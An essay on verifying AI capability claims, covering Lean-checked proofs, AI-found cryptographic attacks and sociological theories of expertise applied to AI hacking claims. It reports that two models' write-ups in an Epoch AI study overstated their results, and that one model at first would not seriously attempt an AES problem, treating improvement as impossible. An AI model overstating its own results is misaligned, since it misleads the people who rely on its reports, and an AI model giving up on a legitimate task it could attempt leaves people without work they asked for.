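On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that computer scientists had used for decades to argue that certain problems are hard. The conjecture concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition specifies values for three variables and holds if at least one of them has its specified value. The question is whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying all the settings can take 2^n attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that, for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, so the number of steps always grows exponentially with n.

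Lance Fortnow, who writes a blog on the theory of computation with Bill Gasarch, explained the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving aside a factor that grows much more slowly, OpenAI's algorithm takes about this many steps, where C is a constant:

2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

As n grows, log log n ÷ √(log n) shrinks towards zero. So however small c is, the exponent eventually falls below cn, and the hypothesis is false.

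OpenAI published a proof in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. A program called the kernel accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the stated definitions, earlier theorems and axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof. Mathematicians have often had to work without such a check. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that he gave up on fully understanding some landmark proofs in his own field, and that sometimes one has to trust the authors and whoever else has read the paper.

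The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains what can still go wrong. An author can fill a gap with the placeholder "sorry", or add an axiom that assumes the thing to be proved. A one-line command lists the axioms behind a theorem, so a reader can see whether it needs any beyond Lean's three standard ones. A determined cheat could also tamper with how Lean interprets the file. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy states the theorem without a proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted file proves exactly that theorem, and in its strictest mode it also checks the proof with several independently written kernels.

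None of this shows that the theorem means what people think it means. A formal version of OpenAI's result has to define a formula, a machine and a step of computation. If a careless definition let the machine do unlimited work in a single step, the kernel would accept a proof of something worthless. Such definitions are also laborious to work with. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of combining a few strings of bits. A computer can obviously do this quickly, but proving it formally for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is very complicated.

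So a person has to read the statement. Computer scientist Stefan Szeider did so the day after the announcement. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he found that the Lean statement correctly expressed the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the paper's. He expressly did not judge whether the proof was correct. According to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), the two bounds differ by a factor of log log n in the exponent, and either would refute the hypothesis.

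Szeider also worked out when the algorithm starts to beat brute force. On any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, it tries every possibility. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer will ever hold an input large enough for the algorithm to help. The claim that AI found a faster way to solve hard problems is therefore true in theory but has no practical use, and the Lean proof supports only the theoretical result.

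Reading a statement is far less work than reading a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that when OpenAI released ten earlier results with Lean proofs, someone checking the translation had to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The release listed its review status as "agent-reviewed", so a human still needed to check those twelve statements. Checking is easier when someone else has already written the statement. Anthropic had a team of AI agents formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and comparator confirmed that their theorem matched the version already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.

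Other proofs of the October result soon appeared. Anthropic released its own refutation, also formalised in Lean. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs with weaker bounds. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow had not verified the proof himself, but he thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". OpenAI had meanwhile arranged for Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, to study the proof with Ryan Williams.

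A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. They wrote that the main ideas were their own, though they had used ChatGPT extensively. A short proof that specialists can follow protects against the one mistake Lean cannot catch, a formal statement that doesn't match the ordinary one. If OpenAI's formal statement had been subtly wrong, people proving the ordinary statement on paper would probably have run into trouble.

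### A concession from the side that loses

HAWK was a method for signing digital documents, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview developed with one researcher. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could exploit it, but had left open whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Mythos Preview found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical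 to attack, and nobody had deployed the scheme.

Very few people can judge an argument about lattice symmetries, but HAWK's designers can. Anthropic sent them the attack in June, so they had at least four weeks to look for a mistake, and they had a strong reason to hope for one. They withdrew HAWK the day after the attack was published, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). They would have had little reason to withdraw it if the attack had failed, so the withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack worked.

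A refusal to concede is weaker evidence than a concession, because designers who refuse may have found an error or may be stubborn. A concession is also evidence only of what the designers could know. HAWK's designers could tell that their scheme was weaker than they had thought, but not how much of the attack was the model's work.

The same Anthropic post contains a result that was much harder to check. Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. The attack requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, so nobody can ever run it. The model found it in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. An attack on a weakened version of another cipher, LEA, runs in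 under an hour on a desktop computer, so a tester can check it by picking a random key and seeing whether the attack recovers it. Although all these results came from the same model and company within a few months, a reader has good reason to be surer of the HAWK and LEA attacks than of the one on AES.

### A specialist who can look it up

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who left behind hundreds of open questions. Within days Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the database of these questions, pointed out that GPT-5 had found solutions other people had already published. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Live in the Future recounts, and Weil deleted it.

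A proof checker would not have caught this. Lean accepts a correct proof whether or not the theorem is new, and the false part of Weil's claim was "previously unsolved". Catching the error took someone who knew the literature. But readers didn't have to trust Bloom much, because once he pointed to the published solutions, anyone with access to a library could confirm that they existed.

The episode is weak evidence about what AI can do now. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that the largest possible number of pairs grew only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements in which the number grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ) for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI sent the proof to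 independent mathematicians before announcing it, and they wrote a companion paper. Bloom was one of the signatories, which added a good deal of credibility because he had shown seven months earlier that he was willing to embarrass the company.

Larger results followed. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that they sometimes predict infinite speeds. This resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, and Quanta Magazine reported that the proof had passed a check in Lean. In October, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI followed with 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. The Erdős embarrassment is now more than a year old and is no longer a good reason to doubt that AI can do original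 mathematics.

### What remains testimony

Lean can verify a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, but that establishes only a mathematical fact. A capability claim also has to include which system produced the proof, how much people helped, what it cost and how often the system fails, none of which Lean can verify.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal model found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input", and that researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Outsiders can check the algorithm, but they have only Anthropic's word that there was no human input. For the HAWK attack, Anthropic reported that a researcher who knew theoretical computer science but not lattices gave occasional guidance, mostly on matters such as how to keep track of ideas.

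Anthropic's account of the AES attack is fuller. At first the model would not seriously attempt the problem because it treated improvement as impossible. The researcher told it to aim higher and sent it three substantive prompts over the three days that led to the main idea. One prompt included the words "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Anthropic published the prompts and the model's reasoning during the key step. This documentation is unusually good and suggests that the researcher contributed persistence more than cryptography, but Anthropic chose what to publish.

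People can also contribute after the model has finished. Bloom wrote of the work on the 1946 conjecture that humans still played "a vital role in discussing, digesting, and improving this proof", as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports. A valid proof does not settle who deserves the credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up Navier–Stokes after learning that he and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had used a particular method on a related problem. Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied the allegations. OpenAI said, in an account quoted by Willison, that its effort began after it heard a rumour that it later connected with the two men.

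The cost of a successful result is easier to interpret alongside the number of failures. OpenAI said that it had spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten results it released in the summer. Willison (2026) noticed that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The October release did include a success rate, which was under 10 per cent. The model solved 372 problems, so it must have attempted more than 3,700. If every attempt cost $2,000 and one in ten succeeded, each solution would cost $20,000 once failures were included. That is still cheap for a major theorem, but it is ten times the cost suggested by the successes alone.

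For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI reported that its agents had produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted, including 130 billion on the one they solved. Willison estimated the total cost at $15 million using the public prices of another OpenAI model, since nobody outside the company knew what the internal one cost to run. At the same prices, the tokens for the solved problem would cost $6.5 million.

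An outsider can remove some of this uncertainty by choosing the problem in advance. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, the physicist turned science writer Matt von Hippel (2026) describes publicly challenging AI companies to carry out a huge calculation in his former field of particle physics. Well-informed people disagreed completely about how far AI would go, and he was reluctant to pick a side. He knew the calculation was hard because he had attempted something similar. Claude completed it within about a month. Because von Hippel had named the task beforehand, Anthropic could not have tried many tasks and picked this one because Claude succeeded. The company could still have kept quiet if Claude had failed, and it published von Hippel's account on its own website.

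### Work that only specialists can judge

Much of what people want from AI can't be verified by running a proof checker or recovering a key. A research project, for example, involves deciding which question is worth asking, which experiment would answer it and what the results mean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished, so the agents could not look them up. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. These authors had contributory expertise, meaning that they could do this kind of research themselves.

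Two questions is a very small sample, and researchers may judge an approach harshly when it differs from their own. But it is hard to think of better judges. A layperson who checked only whether the agents' code ran would have judged the work much too favourably.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and measured the results. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

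Both models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. Epoch AI could see this because it had the human method to compare them with, but a reader with only the write-ups would not have known. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent one. As with the Erdős problem, an outsider may not be able to tell whether a model found an answer or recalled it.

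Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that such results are part of a pattern. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. One plausible cause is that developers can train a model by automatically rewarding right answers, which is much harder when there is no easy way to tell whether an answer is right.

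The evidence that a gap exists is better than the evidence that it is growing. Two rejected projects and one failed invention are too few cases to establish a trend. Showing growth would require scoring open-ended work consistently over several generations of models, and work is open-ended because it is hard to score.

The gap between what can be checked and what a company claims affects whom to ask, even if the gap stays the same size. If a company announces a theorem with a Lean proof, a competitor's engineer can run the checker and one specialist can read the statement, and it hardly matters what either thinks of the company. If the company announces that its model can do the work of a research team, the theorem is poor evidence for that, and so is the opinion of the engineer who checked it. Researchers who have worked on the same questions and examined what the model produced are the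 people to ask. Readers can't confirm those researchers' verdict with a proof checker, so they have to find out much more about them.

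## Matching each claim to the expertise it needs

The researchers who rejected the AI agents' projects in Kirgis and colleagues' study could judge them because they did that kind of research themselves. Most people who comment on a capability claim don't do the work it describes, but some are still worth listening to. *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002), proposes a way to identify them.

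### Who counts, and where to stop

Collins and Evans were writing about public decisions that depend on technical knowledge, such as whether to prefer nuclear power to coal. The public may reject a decision left to official experts, but a government that consults everybody may never decide anything. Sociologists of science had spent about thirty years on the first difficulty, which Collins and Evans call the problem of legitimacy. They had shown that people without scientific qualifications sometimes know things that official scientists overlook. But their work didn't explain where to stop including more people, which Collins and Evans call the problem of extension.

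Their examples include a battery additive called AD-X2, which went on sale in the United States in the 1940s. Scientific advisers concluded that it had no significant effect, and the number of satisfied customers had no bearing on whether it worked. But businesses and individual users lobbied so hard for it that the director of the National Bureau of Standards lost his job. He got it back only after scientists protested.

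Collins and Evans count people as experts if they have relevant experience, whether or not they have certificates. This includes some people without degrees and excludes most scientists on any given question, because a scientist has no more authority than any other citizen on a distant specialism. Everyone else keeps their political rights, but those rights don't make them better at judging a battery of tests.

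Goldman defined an expert by true beliefs. Collins and Evans define one by experience instead, because governments usually have to decide before anyone knows who was right. Collins told Scientific American, in *Scientists Know Better Than You--Even When They're Wrong*, that the task is to separate people who can make sensible contributions from people who can't, and that even those who can will make mistakes. An experienced astrologer is an expert in astrology by this definition, so somebody first has to decide which fields are relevant. Collins and Evans admit that they have almost nothing to say about how to do that.

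### The sheep farmers

In 1986 fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the authorities imposed restrictions that badly affected sheep farming. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied what followed. The farmers knew how their sheep behaved on the hills and where the rainwater went. They had also raised sheep for decades on mildly radioactive land near the Sellafield nuclear plant. But government scientists were reluctant to take their advice.

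Collins and Evans read Wynne's study as showing that the farmers were specialists without certificates, whereas many readers took it to show that ordinary people have scientific expertise. On Collins and Evans's reading, the farmers were a small group whose knowledge was as esoteric as any scientist's. If London financiers had bought the farms just before the disaster and kept the farmers on as managers, the financiers would have had a stake in the outcome but known nothing about sheep.

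Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, trace the scientists' mistake to how they framed the problem. The scientists asked how quickly radioactive isotopes decay and how they interact with soil and plants, questions to which a farmer has little to add. If they had described the problem as the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pasture, they would have seen that they needed the farmers.

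Software has many uncertified experts. Collins and Evans mention computer hackers, whose help computer companies did not always welcome. The volunteers who maintain a widely used program are another example.

### From beer mats to the laboratory

Collins and Evans distinguish several levels of knowledge about a field, which are listed in order in a set of reading notes on their later book, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*. The lowest is beer-mat knowledge, the sort of fact that fits on a beer mat. Knowing how a bishop moves, for example, does not make someone a chess player. The next level, popular understanding, goes deeper and works well enough for settled science, but poorly where specialists are still arguing. The level after that is primary-source knowledge, which comes from reading a field's technical literature. Someone who has worked through an AI company's system card has reached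 this level.

The two highest levels are interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a field, and contributory expertise, which is the ability to do its work. Both require tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. In a technical field, this knowledge includes a sense of which results matter and which ones specialists have quietly stopped believing. According to *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins, 2016), people acquire it by spending time among those who have it.

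A diligent reader of papers can still go badly wrong. In 1996 Joe Weber, a physicist who had claimed for years to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper linking his detections to bursts of gamma rays. Collins (2016) recalls in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* that when he asked specialists about the paper, he found he was the only one who had read it. They had ignored it because Weber's credibility had fallen so low. An outsider could not have learned this from the paper itself. In 2015 a physics preprint server's screening software still accepted the paper.

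The literature on AI models can mislead readers who lack the relevant expertise. Anyone could read Mythos Preview's score on CyberGym, but someone who had worked with such benchmarks was more likely to know that some of CyberGym's tasks were described too vaguely to solve reliably.

Referred expertise is experience of one kind of technical work, applied to another. The manager of a large physics project may never have built the instrument in question, but has usually built something comparable and knows what building involves. Collins and colleagues later divided referred expertise into two kinds. Managers who have learned the new field's language can apply their old technical knowledge to it, while those who haven't can still use general knowledge of how scientists behave. They may know, for instance, that the champion of one approach will often say stridently that rival approaches will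 fail.

### Can someone who only talks about a field really understand it?

Interactional expertise is the most disputed part of the scheme, and the most important for deciding whether to listen to a commentator. Collins and Evans's strong interactional hypothesis holds that someone who has thoroughly immersed themselves in a field's conversation, but has never done its work, can in principle do as well as a practitioner in any test that consists only of talk.

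They tested it with imitation games, adapted from Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge from some group questions two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who is pretending to, and tries to tell which is which. Collins expected colour-blind people to pass as people with normal colour vision, because they have spent their lives among people who talk about colour. He reported that they did.

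In a game with blind and sighted players, blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind, presumably because blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives and few sighted people have the reverse experience. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) pointed out that some players in this study had taken several roles, although the analysis treated their results as independent. They ran a stricter version in which eight blind and eight sighted people described their thoughts while crossing a street, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Different participants then judged the transcripts one at a time. Arsal and colleagues also concluded that people can acquire a group's tacit knowledge by immersion.

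The harder case is a technical specialty. Collins had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists without doing any physics. A physicist sent seven non-mathematical questions to Collins and to another physicist. Nine other physicists then read the answers without knowing who wrote them. Seven could not tell which respondent was the physicist, and two picked Collins.

In 2015 Collins ran the test again with more people and eight new questions. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers out of 32. Three other gravitational-wave physicists averaged 27, and Collins scored 25. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work averaged 17.

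More surprisingly, the specialists rated the astronomers' answers, on average, only a little better than "unconvincing". The astronomer who did best had learned about the subject from seminars, popular articles and papers read for review committees. The markers' backgrounds also affected the scores. When two social scientists from outside the field marked the same answers, every group scored between 17 and 20, and Collins came top. Two physicists from other specialties also marked the answers. One gave the specialists higher marks but put Collins with the outsiders, and the other marked almost at random.

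The samples are tiny, and Collins designed the study, competed in it and wrote it up. One sociologist passing after nearly a decade of immersion doesn't show that many people could. The results do show that a person can become fluent in a field without practising it, and they count against the idea that being a scientist is enough.

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, give an example of this fluency in an argument. In 2000 Collins was debating with Barry Barish, director of the LIGO detector project. LIGO had a prototype with 40-metre arms and was building detectors with 4-kilometre arms. Barish said that the prototype had already reduced noise to the level the large detectors needed, and that the hundredfold increase in length would supply the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the large detectors would recycle their laser light, which the prototype had not done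 when it produced those results, and whether this might introduce noise that nobody had measured. Barish agreed that it might, but thought that hard work could deal with such noise and that it did not threaten the project.

Collins could not have built either machine, but he knew where the test differed from what it was supposed to represent. Someone equally fluent in computer security would ask whether a simulated network had defenders, or whether a test browser still had its sandbox. Asking a good question doesn't make the questioner right, though, and LIGO went on to detect gravitational waves.

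Interactional expertise also goes out of date. In the 2015 game, Collins marked the physicists down on a question about why someone might build a detector underground. He thought the main reason was to escape the gravitational effect of moving air. That had been the accepted answer ten years earlier, but specialists had since concluded that ripples in the ground mattered more. AI changes faster, so a commentator on it could fall just as far behind in a year.

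### Who decides what the question is?

A year after the scheme appeared, two well-known sociologists of science objected that deciding what a question is about is already a political act (Jasanoff 2003, *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*; Wynne 2003, *Seasick on the Third Wave?*). If they are right, nobody can identify the experts first and leave politics until later, because what the question is about determines who the experts are. Wynne held that all citizens of a democracy are, in principle, entitled to decide what a question is about. Jasanoff and Simmet (2017), in *No funeral bells*, argue more generally that political life produces knowledge and norms together.

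In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, Wynne (2008) complained that Collins and Evans had misunderstood his argument. His main concern was how officials define public issues, rather than how much expertise the farmers had. When officials call something a "risk issue", they assume that the public cares only about risk, and they then explain any disagreement as ignorance of the science. One farmer told Wynne about a difficulty that learning more science would not have solved. Many farmers suspected that Sellafield was partly to blame for the contamination, but this man's brother and some of his neighbours worked there, and voicing that suspicion would have strained relationships he depended on.

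The framing of a capability claim can also affect which questions evaluators consider. Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as part of a race between defenders and attackers to find flaws first. For curl's overworked maintainers, an equally pressing question was who would deal with all the reports. An expert on exploits could assess the race well without noticing the maintainers' problem.

Collins and colleagues reply that everyone should have a say in what society wants to know (political framing), while people with expertise should decide which kinds of knowledge are needed to find out (technical formulation). They concede that experts can't always be trusted with technical formulation, since the scientists in Cumbria got it wrong. Their remedy is a group of specialists and social scientists who understand well how science works, whom they call the Owls, though someone would still have to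 choose the group's members.

The reply seems good enough for narrow claims. Whether a model took over a particular simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts is not a political question, although someone chose to simulate that network rather than a hospital's. Jasanoff and Wynne are more convincing on claims about severe consequences, because penetration testers have no special authority on which harms a society should find intolerable.

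It is also harder to agree on who the specialists are in AI than in physics, where Collins developed his ideas and where people more or less agree on this. Collins and Evans say the core of a dispute in such a field is often a dozen scientists, or half a dozen research groups. A claim about AI hacking involves at least two specialties, and members of each can reasonably regard members of the other as outsiders.

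Under Collins and Evans's scheme, when two groups need to combine their knowledge, only one has to learn the other's language, and that group should take responsibility for combining it. In Cumbria, the scientists should have done this, since the farmers were unlikely to learn radiation ecology. In a dispute over AI hacking, it makes sense to look for AI researchers who have spent years among security professionals, or the other way round. An evaluator that employs both kinds of people may have solved the problem internally. The scheme doesn't show how to weigh the two groups' claims when they contradict each other, which Collins and Evans left for later work.

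### When experts trespass

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes trespassers as people with real expertise in one field who pass judgment on a question in another, where they lack the relevant evidence or skills. Linus Pauling, for example, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease, against the view of medical researchers. Such people are clever, used to being right and easy to believe, but they lack the knowledge to recognize their mistakes.

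Collins and Evans observed that scientists just outside a specialty tend to be surer about its disputes than the specialists are. Scientists at the centre of a dispute hear every counter-argument and make up their minds slowly, while those just outside receive a simplified account. A confident verdict from a neighbouring field may therefore reflect how little of the argument its scientists have heard.

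Trespassing is a fault when a question belongs mainly to another field and the trespasser ignores what experts in that field know. But some questions, which Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, need evidence and skills from more than one field, and hardly anyone can answer one alone without trespassing. It is sensible to work with people from the other field, or at least to hold one's conclusions less firmly. Trespassers can also argue that their skills carry over, but they need to show that this is true.

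Judging whether an AI model could break into a bank requires knowledge of both AI and security. An engineer who has trained such models and a security professional would each have to go outside their own field to answer the question, so pointing out that someone has done so doesn't refute their answer. A critic has to show which part of the answer depends on knowledge the speaker lacks.

### Four kinds of claim and five groups

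The table below applies these distinctions to claims about AI hacking. It describes the expertise of typical members of each group. It does not cover access to the evidence, which people with the right expertise may lack and people without it may have.

| | Test performance | Gain over earlier models | Effect in the field | Social consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Contributory: staff build and run such tests | Contributory: staff built the earlier models too | Contributory only for systems its security staff have worked on | Contributory on how soon rivals may catch up |
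| **AI practitioner** | Contributory on how tools and budgets affect scores; often only popular understanding of the hacking | Contributory: uses each new model | Referred at best: knows technical work, but not this work | Contributory on how models spread |
| **Security professional** | Contributory on how hard the task is; often little on running models | Contributory on whether the attacks are better; little on why | Contributory, for the kinds of system they attack or defend | Contributory on how attackers and defenders behave |
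| **Outside evaluator** | Contributory: designs and runs tests | Contributory: gives successive models the same tests | Contributory if it employs people who have done the work; otherwise interactional | Usually interactional |
| **Academic critic** | Contributory if they study testing; otherwise primary-source knowledge | Contributory on statistics and fair comparison, if trained in them | Primary-source knowledge, unless they research security | Contributory if they study crime, economics or institutions |

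To judge test performance, an evaluator needs to know how to get a model's best performance, which depends on its instructions, tools and budget. Otherwise they may run the model badly and conclude that it is weak. They also need to be able to tell whether the task was really hard and whether the model solved it in the intended way, or they may be too impressed by a trivial exploit.

Evaluating a claim that a new model is better at hacking than an older one takes more knowledge of experimental design than of hacking. The evaluator has to notice if the new model had a larger budget or better supporting software, or if the test had become so easy that it no longer separated the two models. A critic who has never hacked anything can be good at this. A security professional who tried only the new model has less to offer on this kind of claim than on any other.

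The order changes for effects in the field. In July 1984, Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that anyone not convinced by this would never be convinced. Other experts noticed that the board had removed the rails beyond the point of impact and the wheels of the flask's wagon. Leaving either in place could have made the crash worse. That December, American agencies crashed an airliner filled with a fuel designed to resist fire, and it burned spectacularly. Newspapers called the fuel a failure, but specialists pointed out that the crash was more severe than planned and that some passengers could have escaped.

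Collins and Evans use both crashes to argue that watching a demonstration does not equip people to interpret it. The Firefox experiment had a similar omission, since the test program lacked the browser's outer layers of protection. Security professionals are most likely to notice such omissions and know how much they matter. But their knowledge is specific to the systems they work on, so a browser specialist may be little better than an AI engineer at judging claims about a power station's control systems.

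No group has contributory expertise in the whole question of social consequences. Collins and Evans distinguish sciences in which disputes can eventually be settled from those that deal with unique historical trends, such as the climate. Questions of the second kind are even harder when the outcome depends on what people decide to do, as it does with the spread of AI hacking. If companies repair their software because of a warning, the predicted harm may never occur. A forecast therefore has to combine what AI practitioners know about the spread of models, what security professionals know about criminals, and what economists know about companies that put off repairs. Even a distinguished expert who makes a forecast alone is relying on other people's expertise for most of it.

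### Four hard cases

A professor of machine learning says that an AI model can't really hack. If the professor means that the test was unfair, or that the model may have seen the answers in training, the professor could be speaking from expertise. If the point is that the attacks would never get past a bank's monitoring, the professor is probably relying on referred expertise at best. That claim deserves more weight if the professor has worked closely with people who attack or defend banks. Newport, for example, took his objections to the Firefox experiment from a security researcher, which is a sensible way to comment on a field outside one's own.

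A penetration tester with twenty years' experience who has never run the model can still judge how realistic a simulated attack is. She knows what usually happens between finding a flaw and doing damage, so she can say which steps the simulation left out and which would have set off an alarm. She can't know how the model would respond to those obstacles, so her most valuable statements are conditional. For example, she might say that if the model behaves as the published logs suggest, it would fail on the networks she tests, and explain why. When she says flatly that no AI could do her job, she is relying on an impression of AI that may come from a much older model. A month of using the current one would fill most of this gap in her knowledge.

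A maintainer knows one codebase very well. When Stenberg's team rejected most of the vulnerabilities that the model had reported in curl, hardly anyone was better placed to judge. But the curl results don't show what the model would find in neglected software. Maintainers see the false alarms in their own project but not the serious flaws that the model finds elsewhere. Collins and Evans make a similar point about planning disputes. People who live beside a proposed quarry know exactly how it will harm the area, but they may know nothing about its benefits to the wider region.

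Someone who maintains important software may have no formal qualification in security, and this can keep their knowledge out of the evidence. *What Makes An Expert?* (Mark Díaz and Angela Smith, 2024) reviewed more than a hundred machine-learning papers that had used human experts. The papers often failed to define expertise, and they rarely sought knowledge from outside formal education or professional certification. A study that recruited security experts by their degrees would miss many of the people who keep important software running. When a company announces that its model performs "at expert level", the experts might be leading vulnerability researchers or graduates who had taken a course, so it is worth finding out who they were.

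The last case is a journalist who has covered technology for ten years. Collins and Evans include "high level journalists" among the people who may acquire interactional expertise without practising in the field. The paper *On interactional expertise* objects that this puts journalists, activists, critics and sociologists on the same level. The objection is fair if journalists are credited with this expertise because of their job. A journalist might gain real fluency from ten years of long conversations with people who break into networks, but would gain only popular understanding from rewriting company announcements.

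A reader can judge which fields a journalist knows from the questions they asked. In April 2026 a fluent security reporter would have wanted to know whether the test networks had defenders and how many of the reported flaws were false alarms, but might not have thought to ask whether the older model had the same budget, because that question comes from AI research. Collins and Evans think that a translator between two groups needs interactional expertise in both, and few journalists have had time to acquire it in both security and AI. A newspaper could get much of the benefit by assigning its security reporter and its AI reporter to the same story.

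## Judging attacks on who counts as an expert

People who disagree about what an AI model can do also disagree about who is entitled to judge it. Enthusiasts complain that the critics have never built a model, and critics complain that the enthusiasts are doing marketing. Some of these complaints help a reader assess the disputed claim, but others don't, because people would make them whether the claim was true or false.

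The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) called such arguments "boundary work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. Scientists do boundary work when they publicly use selected features of science, such as its methods or values, to place a rival outside it.

Philosophers had long tried to find a property that all science has and nothing else does. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, meaning that observations could in principle prove a scientific theory wrong. By 1983 many scholars thought the search had failed, and the philosopher Larry Laudan dismissed the question as a pseudo-problem. Gieryn noticed that people still separated science from non-science every day. Schools taught chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funded some physicists but did not fund psychics. He wanted to know how people drew the line and what they gained by drawing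 it.

### Three reasons to draw a line

One reason to attack someone's standing as an expert is to expand the authority of one's own field. The physicist John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted more public money and teaching posts for science, and the Church and the engineers were both obstacles. He described science as empirical and useful when he argued against the Church, and he backed a proposal to test prayer by having the nation pray for one hospital and comparing its death rates before and after. Nobody ran the experiment. The engineers were at least as empirical and useful as he was, so when he argued against them he described science as theoretical and pursued for its own sake, and asked what practical value Homer's *Iliad* had. He also advised the government on lighthouses, traditionally a matter for engineers, and resigned in protest when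 it preferred the engineers' advice.

Another reason for such attacks is to expel a rival who claims to belong to the same field. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. Anatomists there replied that the theory was too vague to test, that its supporters had religious ambitions, and that they appealed to popular opinion instead of to experts. George Combe, the leading local phrenologist, answered that the experts were prejudiced, as they had been against Galileo. In 1818 he told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. The anatomists won, and Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of logic. He also failed to get a phrenological section into the British Association for the Advancement of Science.

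Scientists who already have authority may draw a line between science and technology to protect their autonomy. In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific publication because it feared that the Soviet Union was using American research to build weapons. A National Academy of Sciences panel responded that universities weren't to blame because they produced basic knowledge, not recipes for hardware, and that the government should therefore leave them alone. But the panel tied science closely to technology when it discussed funding, writing that America's technological lead depended on basic research and hinting that this research deserved more money.

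### The same moves over AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has been a target of boundary work and has also practised it. His *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists names that sceptics had called people who worry about advanced AI, including "pseudoscientific", "luddite" and "alchemists". These are attempts at expulsion, like the anatomists'. But he also called his most extreme opponents "deniers", and he wrote that "most expert AI Researchers are not AI Safety Researchers", comparing them to experts on cement who pronounce on where a building's emergency exits should go. That argument would make his own field the authority on a subject that AI researchers had thought was theirs, as Tyndall tried to do with lighthouses.

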